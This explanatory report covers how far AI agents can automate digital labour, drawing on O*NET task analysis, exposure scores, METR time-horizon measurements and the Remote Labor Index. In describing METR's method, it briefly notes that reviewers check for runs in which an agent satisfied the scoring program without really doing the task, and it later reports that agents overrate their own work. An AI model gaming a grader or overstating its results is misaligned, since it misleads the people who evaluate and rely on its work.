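# AI Agents and the Automation of Digital Labour: Capabilities, Productivity, Jobs and Forecasts

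## What is digital labour, and how much of it is there?

Digital labour is paid work that a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection, such as bookkeeping, programming, translation or customer support by chat. Some sources call it remote work, because people could in principle do it from home. An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code, and takes many steps by itself to complete a task. If a spreadsheet doesn't add up, a chatbot can explain why, while an agent can also open the file, trace the error, correct it and email the new version. Because an agent acts through a computer, digital labour is the work it could take over without a robot.

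Economists distinguish between automation, in which an AI agent does a task, and augmentation, in which it helps a person do it. The same agent can do both in the same office. Which one happens depends a good deal on reliability, the probability that the agent completes a given task correctly, including when somebody repeats the task or changes it slightly. If an agent reconciles nineteen accounts out of twenty correctly and gives no sign of which one it got wrong, a person still has to check all twenty.

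### From an occupation to its tasks

Economists mostly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one, because it is hard to say whether a machine can do a whole job. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) credits David Autor and colleagues with popularising this approach in 2003. Autor's group found that the American shift away from routine work between 1960 and 1998 came overwhelmingly from changes in the tasks within occupations, so an analysis of whole occupations would have missed most of it.

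The task lists come from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database contains 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with data, and more than 19,000 task statements. Workers in each occupation rate each task's relevance, importance and frequency. A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of them call it relevant and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. Most of the others are "supplemental".

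Accountants and auditors, who held about 1.6 million US jobs in 2024 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, do work that is only partly digital. Peirce College's *Accountants and Auditors*, a careers page that reproduces an O\*NET list, gives thirty tasks for them, twenty of them core. Many are plainly digital, such as preparing adjusting journal entries, reconciling accounts that disagree and computing taxes owed. Others are not, such as inspecting cash on hand, examining inventory to verify the ledger (which may mean walking round a warehouse), interviewing workers and auditing some taxpayers on site. Some tasks fall in between, like conferring with company officials about regulatory matters, which could be done by video call if the officials agree. The law also requires any accountant who files a report with the US securities regulator to be a licensed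 Certified Public Accountant, a limit that no task list shows.

Accounting is perhaps mostly digital labour. National counts combine thousands of judgements like this into one number, using quite different methods.

### Why the counts differ

The best-known count comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman had no direct measure of remote work. (O\*NET still lacks one but has announced it for a future release in *What's New?* (2026).) Instead, they used O\*NET's surveys to pick fifteen conditions that rule out working from home, for example that most workers are outdoors every day, that handling and moving objects is very important, or that the average worker uses email less than once a month. They counted an occupation as possible to do at home if it met none of these conditions. Weighting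 occupations by employment, they found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home. In business and financial operations, which includes accountants, the share was 88%. Jobs that can be done at home pay better than average and account for 46% of all US wages, assuming hours are the same in every occupation.

Dingel and Neiman describe the 37% as an upper bound, and the details support this. Their rule classifies 98% of America's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, as they were doing at the time. Classifying teachers as unable to do so would lower the total by about six percentage points. The rule also includes childcare workers and couriers but excludes travel agents and telephone operators, probably because those last two jobs involve dealing with the public. When Dingel and Neiman rated jobs manually, they reached the opposite result for all four. In 2018, less than a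 quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day, far below the upper bound.

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked which work AI could automate without robots, because robots have improved more slowly than language models. He used the answer to estimate how much the economy would grow if that work were automated. He had the language model GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks were labelled remote, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled that way. Counting only the top three tasks raised the share to 18%.

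The 34% is a share of tasks and the 37% is a share of jobs, with big occupations counting for more, so their closeness is more or less a coincidence. The gap between 37% and 13% is harder to explain. Barnett attributes it to the pandemic, which changed people's standards for what they could do acceptably from home. That seems right for teachers, but the difference between the tests probably matters as much. Dingel and Neiman counted an occupation as doable from home unless something ruled it out, whereas Barnett required all five of an occupation's tasks to be judged doable remotely, so a single inventory check is enough to exclude it. The 13% is also a share of occupations, not weighted by how many people work in each.

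If each task had an independent 34% chance of being remote, all five top tasks would be remote in about half of one percent of occupations (0.34⁵). The actual share is 13%, nearly thirty times as high. Remote tasks therefore cluster in certain occupations, but not enough to make most of those occupations fully remote.

Small changes in the rule for identifying computer tasks can greatly change how many are counted, so any share should be quoted with the rule that produced it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used GPT-4o to filter O\*NET's 18,796 tasks down to those that workers can finish on a computer and do more than monthly, in occupations that mainly use computers. This left 2,131 tasks, or 11%. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) applied the same procedure more loosely, after finding that GPT-4o had excluded nurses and teachers, and kept 10,131 tasks, or 54%.

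The strict count is the relevant one for replacing whole workers. An agent that did every remote task perfectly could do a third of the tasks on Barnett's list, but most occupations would still need a person for the remaining tasks. The count doesn't show whether employers would then cut staff, increase output or change the job.

The figures also cover only the United States. When Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to other countries, they found that over 40% of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done at home, compared with fewer than 25% in Mexico and Turkey. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that occupations with a larger share of digital tasks tended to be more cognitive and less routine, according to standard economic measures of task content.

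### How exposure scores work

Remoteness shows only that a task passes through a computer. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI. Human annotators and GPT-4 sorted O\*NET tasks and work activities into three classes:

- E0: a language model saves little or no time, or makes the output worse.
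- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not do that, but software built on top of the model could.

An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks in E1 and E2, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones. The score has three versions, which give E2 tasks zero, half or full weight. For an occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, two in E1 and four in E2, the scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

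| Score | Formula | Average occupation (human labels) | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | E1 | 14% | 3% |
| β | E1 + 0.5 × E2 | 30% | 19% |
| ζ | E1 + E2 | 46% | 49% |

The headline result is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half. This uses β, which gives a weight of one half to exposure that depends on additional software, most of which did not yet exist in 2023. With the chatbot alone, the 19% share falls to 3%.

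Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their scores. The scores do not distinguish augmentation from displacement, so a worker in a high-scoring occupation could become more valuable or lose the job. They also include no forecast of adoption. The annotators estimated time savings rather than measuring them, and they knew language models well but were mostly unfamiliar with the occupations. More generally, adding up separate tasks gives a poor picture of a job if it depends on tacit skills missing from the task list, or if some tasks cannot start until others end.

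The scores are also dated. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that average exposure diverged 3.6-fold when Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the same rubric. The disagreement was largest for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, so the newer models' greater capability doesn't fully explain it. *AI Exposure Scores* also cites Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly correlated, in some cases negatively. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods often reached contradictory conclusions.

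Estimates disagree partly because a share of tasks is not the same as a share of working time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated how long workers spend on each task by combining O\*NET's data on frequency with a language model's ranking of tasks by how long they take each time. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed (treatment plans, records, referrals), but these take up only 16% of working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are exposed, and these take up 89% of working time. Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Bookkeeping clerks, telemarketers and customer service representatives dropped off the list, while actuaries, economists and computer programmers joined it. The direction of these shifts is easier to trust than the exact percentages, because the durations rest on the model's rankings. The researchers checked those rankings against ten or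 eleven workers in each of five occupations and found moderate agreement, about the same as between one worker and the rest.

### The drop-in remote worker

Exposure scores divide a job into tasks. Some AI researchers think this misses where the technology is going, towards an agent that a firm could take on much as it takes on a remote employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, called this a "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. He thought it needed three abilities that the chatbots of the time lacked. It would have to learn the firm's context, as a new hire does by reading documents and old messages and talking to colleagues. It would have to work on one project for weeks. It would also have to use a computer as a person does, joining calls and working in the firm's ordinary software.

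Aschenbrenner also argued that the economic value of AI could jump instead of climbing gradually. He reasoned that weaker AI tools are hard to adopt because a firm has to rebuild its workflows around them, while a drop-in worker would fit into existing workflows. Firms might therefore still be struggling with the weaker tools when the drop-in worker arrived.

This is plausible for a job that somebody already does remotely, because the logins, the message channels and a manager used to supervising at a distance are already in place. It is less plausible for mixed jobs, and by Barnett's stricter test most occupations are mixed. An accounting firm with a perfect agent still needs somebody to count the stock and a licensed accountant to make the filings. It could give the ledgers to agents and the site visits to a smaller staff, but that would be the kind of reorganisation that the drop-in worker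 was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Capability, adoption and jobs

Arguments about AI and work often conflate what agents can do, what firms adopt, and what happens to employment and output. Lund and colleagues quote a similar complaint from Karger and colleagues, who want debates to separate progress in AI capabilities from its economic effects and from policy choices. Adoption should also be treated separately, because it can lag far behind capability. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) makes the same distinction between data on theoretical exposure, which concern what workers could be doing with AI, and records of use, which concern what they are doing.

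In accounting, an agent's capability is how often it can reconcile a client's books correctly. Adoption depends on whether the firm gives the agent access to the ledger, who checks its work, and who is responsible for its mistakes. If adoption lets each accountant handle twice as many clients, employment falls when the number of clients stays the same, but it may not fall if cheaper accounting attracts many more clients.

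The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software, including AI, to take over some routine accounting tasks such as data entry. In August 2025 it still projected 5% more accountants in 2034 than in 2024, because it expected demand to grow and the work to move towards advice and analysis. Whether someone accepts that projection can depend on how quickly they expect firms to adopt agents and how much more accounting they think clients want, as well as on how capable they think agents are.

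## How long a task can AI agents finish, and how reliably?

Hours of human work are a convenient unit for measuring an agent's capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs an agent on the same tasks. It then calculates the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's chance of success falls to a stated level. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

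A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task repeated, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

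### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. Inferring the rules that convert one data format into another, and writing a script to apply them, takes about an hour. Among the eight-hour tasks is rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on graphics chips. The calculation then goes as follows:

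1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. The task's human time is the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so that attempts of two hours and eight hours average out at four.
2. The agent attempts each task several times (METR now uses six runs), and a program scores each attempt. METR's reviewers also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task.
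3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, of the form log(p/(1−p)) = a − b × log₂(t), where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by the same amount. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies that the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling. At that rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on about 80% of two-hour tasks, 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks.

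### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR then revised its task set, expanding it to 228 tasks, and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. For models released since 2023, METR found that the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. Some of this apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed the tasks, the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which shifted both the trend and the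 individual estimates.

The revised tasks also soon became too easy for the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is a limit of the test rather than of the models.

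METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing reporting by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months. The one-week figure is less certain than it may seem, because most of the human times in the new task set are still estimates.

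The update also included tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its own researchers might use, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

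The difference is probably due partly to how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check the answer at once. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. The 3.6-month figure is therefore best understood as a rate for checkable work. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a comparable rate for them.

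There is even less evidence about the newest models. METR (2026) described Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information that Anthropic supplied.

### What higher reliability costs

A horizon at 50% describes an agent that fails half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in human time. Its chance of getting through two hours is then its chance of getting through one hour, squared, and success decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t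 is

p = 2^(−t/h)

and the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate q is h × log₂(1/q). For 80% that comes to 0.32 × h, and for 99% to only 0.0145 × h.

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The last column uses METR's logistic curve instead, with the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons that Kwa and colleagues found.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, logistic curve |
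|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |

On either curve, an agent that can finish a week's work half the time succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take well under an hour. The 99% row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates.

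Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, seems too optimistic about short tasks. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon on the original tasks at 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, as tdo noted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. That difference alone could be chance, since METR's interval for the 50% figure ran from 68 to 281 minutes. But the model's prediction was also too high for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at 30 minutes compared with a reported 20. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the 2025 paper is also wider than the threefold gap the model implies. If METR's logistic curve is right, Ord's model is also too pessimistic about long tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it gives a 6% chance of success on a 160-hour task, while the logistic curve gives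 about 23%.

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would be about 60% if every run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve.

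Retrying a failed task therefore helps much less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed third of tasks in the GPT-5 pattern, its overall success rate is 50%. But a second attempt at a failed task succeeds only one time in six, because most failures are on tasks that the agent can't do at all. Knowing in advance which tasks the agent can do would help much more than retrying.

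### Whose hours, and what kind of task?

METR warns that its measure is based on people who are skilled but new to the task, like freelancers or recent hires. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a small set of real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. At those ratios, a task that METR counts as two hours might take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. The measure is therefore closer to the time an outsider would need than to the time a firm's own experienced staff would need.

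The tasks are also less messy than most work. Each has complete instructions and a program to score the result, and none depends on dealing with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR later found that performance also drops substantially when the work is scored on its overall quality.

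Kwa and colleagues argue mainly that these problems shorten the horizons without obviously slowing their growth. Agents improved at about the same pace on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and horizons grew even faster on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems. This is reasonable evidence about software, although they acknowledged that progress could still be slower on the tasks in a software engineer's job. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

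METR's logistic fit assumes that lengthening a task from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs fairly steadily. Progress through that range, which includes much of the GPT-4 era, was therefore less impressive than METR's chart made it look. For the strongest models in the data, the new curves are nearly the same as METR's, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

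Nguyen and Fithian's warning about longer tasks matters more now. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond the 30 hours or so that the old tasks covered. It could level off again, so that a small real improvement greatly lengthens measured horizons, or rise steeply, so that a large one barely lengthens them. METR's usual fit would not reveal either pattern. Task length may also be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. Studies that Nguyen and Fithian cite found that it predicts success poorly in video understanding and in a broad sample of economically relevant tasks, and it doesn't predict success well on freelance projects either.

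A further weakness is that METR treats its human times as exact, although most come from a few attempts or from an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved a good deal more:

- Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
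- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking account of people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task probably takes longer than ten hours, but METR averages only the successes.

The doubling time is sturdier than the horizons themselves because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data can't show whether it did. METR would then have understated how long those tasks take a typical professional, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the measured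 growth.

### Agents on companies' own work

All these checks use tasks that somebody designed for testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents in the course of their work. In October 2026 the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also highlights this contrast. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so a single time horizon for "software" hides large differences between kinds of work.

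A 46% success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, far below the working week that METR reports. The speed of improvement is harder to compare because it depends on the assumed success curve. If METR's logistic slope applied to OpenAI's tasks, going from 23% to 46% in seven months would mean the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's trend. Ord's curve gives a doubling time of seven to eight months from the same figures. Researchers may also have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

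Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compared the company data with METR's trend at 80% reliability, where the gap is wider. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI after an adjustment. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates derived from METR's chart for the same models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts, and concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work.

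The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Naam derives the larger numbers in the comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from METR measurements. Naam then converts the score into a time horizon, and any error in that conversion distorts the ratio. Naam lists this among critics' objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published no comparable data, is well ahead of both companies.

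The critics' remaining objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If a researcher asks an agent to fix a fault that has no fix, or to find an effect that isn't there, the agent fails however short the task is. If one task in five is like this, agents can't reach an 80% success rate at any length. OpenAI's figures are consistent with some effect of this kind. Under Ord's model, 46% success at around three hours implies an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. That is three times Naam's figure, so agents at OpenAI must be failing on many short tasks as well as long ones. Vague instructions or missing context could have the same effect, and those would be real limits on using agents at work.

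Much of the remaining gap could come from whose hours are counted. OpenAI's task lengths may reflect how fast its own researchers work on code they know, whereas METR's reflect how fast newcomers work. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code, and dividing Naam's ratio of 33 by that range leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times. The correction is rough because the range comes from a few repairs to METR's own software, but it suggests that METR's and OpenAI's figures conflict less than Naam's ratio implies. For a firm deciding whether to give an agent a task that its own staff would otherwise do, the relevant measure is how long those staff would take.

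Epoch AI tested six models more directly by giving them real tasks from its own work and judging the results by the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met that standard, not even the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

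## How much paid remote work can agents do to a client's standard?

Epoch AI's test used one organisation's work. The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to 240 freelance projects, with people judging whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In July 2026, the best agent met that standard on about 16% of the projects.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, a joint project of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and bought past projects from them for an average of $41 each. They added some work from elsewhere on the internet, with its makers' permission. After removing projects that were incomplete or impossible to judge on screen,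 they had 240 left, in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

Each project consists of a brief, any files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5) and charging an average of $633 (median $200). Together, the projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000.

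The agent gets the brief and the files and must complete the project without asking questions. Three trained judges compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether it is worse, as good or better. They are told to judge as a reasonable client would and to overlook any small flaw that the professional's version shares. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

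In the first round the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were reliable. They rejected nearly everything, and two judges who each rejected 97% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every acceptance, and when they reviewed 50 random projects themselves they found no good work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

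### From 2.5% to 15.8%

These are the main scores on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The project counts follow from the percentages.

| Agent | Result by | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
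| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has two published scores. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both gave 16.1%. The Decoder explained that the judges had results for only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. The leaderboard now gives 15.8%, as does the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first score matches 35 successes out of 218 and the second matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably ran the missing 22 projects later and accepted three of them, which makes 15.8% the better figure.

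The leaderboard gives no confidence interval. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, a 95% interval for Fable 5 would be about 12% to 21%, still far above the first scores. The early successes were also on cheaper projects than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

Fable 5 was the newest model on the leaderboard in late July 2026, so the 15.8% predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and today's best agents probably do better. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that can use the same desktop applications as people, the skill the Center for AI Safety considered weakest in the agents it tested in July.

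### What changed besides the model

The agents of July 2026 also had much more help than those of 2025. In the first round, Scale AI's set-up for operating a computer ended a session after an hour by default, and the agents spent an average of $2.34 of the $30 budget for each project. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its own company's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. Each agent had up to 24 hours to work, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip where a project needed one.

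The evaluators also added a second agent as a critic, because they had found that agents overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends back its objections. The first agent revises until the critic has no more objections or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. Since the median project paid the professional $200, an agent that used up the larger budget would often save the client little.

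The Center for AI Safety published no score for an older model with all this help, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise comes from the models. Two comparisons suggest that they account for much of it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the evaluators had already installed more software and greatly extended the time limit when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same tools and the same kind of critic, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8. Fable 5's larger budget may have contributed, although the evaluators set both models' limits so that most projects would finish within them.

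### Why a client would reject the work

One of the projects is the redesign of a flat. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some measurements, and wants:

- three designs for the bathroom, each with realistic images from at least three angles, samples of the finishes, and the 3D model itself;
- six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches although the original plan is metric;
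- for the chosen layout, detailed plans of the lighting, toilet, electrical equipment and floor finishes;
- a clean tracing of the original floor plan, to scale, in a format that design software can open.

GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was a misshapen block without surface materials. The brief asks for a model because a client cannot use a picture to see the room from another angle, change the tiles or take measurements. The picture alone might win a quick comparison, but the delivery as a whole is useless for renovating a bathroom.

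Fable 5 drew a more accurate plan and built a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety still judged that a client wouldn't accept the work as finished. In another project, the client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. The Center found Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier AI models, but on close inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded.

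The 2025 agents often failed in more obvious ways. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments on about 400 deliveries and found poor quality in 46%, missing or incomplete work in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly in sound editing, advertising images, reports and interactive charts, where they could do nearly all the work by writing text or code or by calling an image or audio tool.

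### Why automated judges accept too much

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it with an agent that opens both deliveries in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center then adjusted the agent's threshold until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, in line with the human judges.

The automated judge accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. For GPT-5.5, that is 43 acceptances to the human judges' 15, so at least 28 of the automated judge's acceptances were wrong. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work agents can do.

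The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To check a 3D model, for example, someone has to open the file in the right program, rotate the model and notice that it doesn't match the picture. An agent that is bad at using such programs will miss the fault whether it is making the file or checking it.

The AI critic may have made this worse. The July agents revised their work until the critic had no more objections, so the remaining faults were disproportionately ones that AI reviewers miss. A threshold based on older, less polished work would then be too lenient. The Center for AI Safety didn't test this explanation, but it would account for why the judge's error appeared only with the newest models.

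### Longer projects are not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they took the professional, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. This conflicts with the assumption behind METR's time horizon that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

This is unlikely to be only noise. If success followed the curve that METR found for software tasks, the odds of success would fall about tenfold between a three-hour project and a 48-hour one. Fable 5 had only 38 successes, but that is probably enough to detect a fall that steep. However, the professionals reported their own times, and times are missing for 16% of the projects.

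The more likely reason is that the kind of work matters more than its length. An agent can fail at tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or testing a real-time game, because it has to hear the music or keep up with the game. It may take only a few minutes to make digital art or write a program that would take a person many hours. Longer projects could still be harder within a single field, as they are in programming, even if an average across 23 fields doesn't show it.

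### GDPval and other tests of office work

Scores are many times higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI's researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. They picked 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in those sectors, including editors, compliance officers and real estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote as a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

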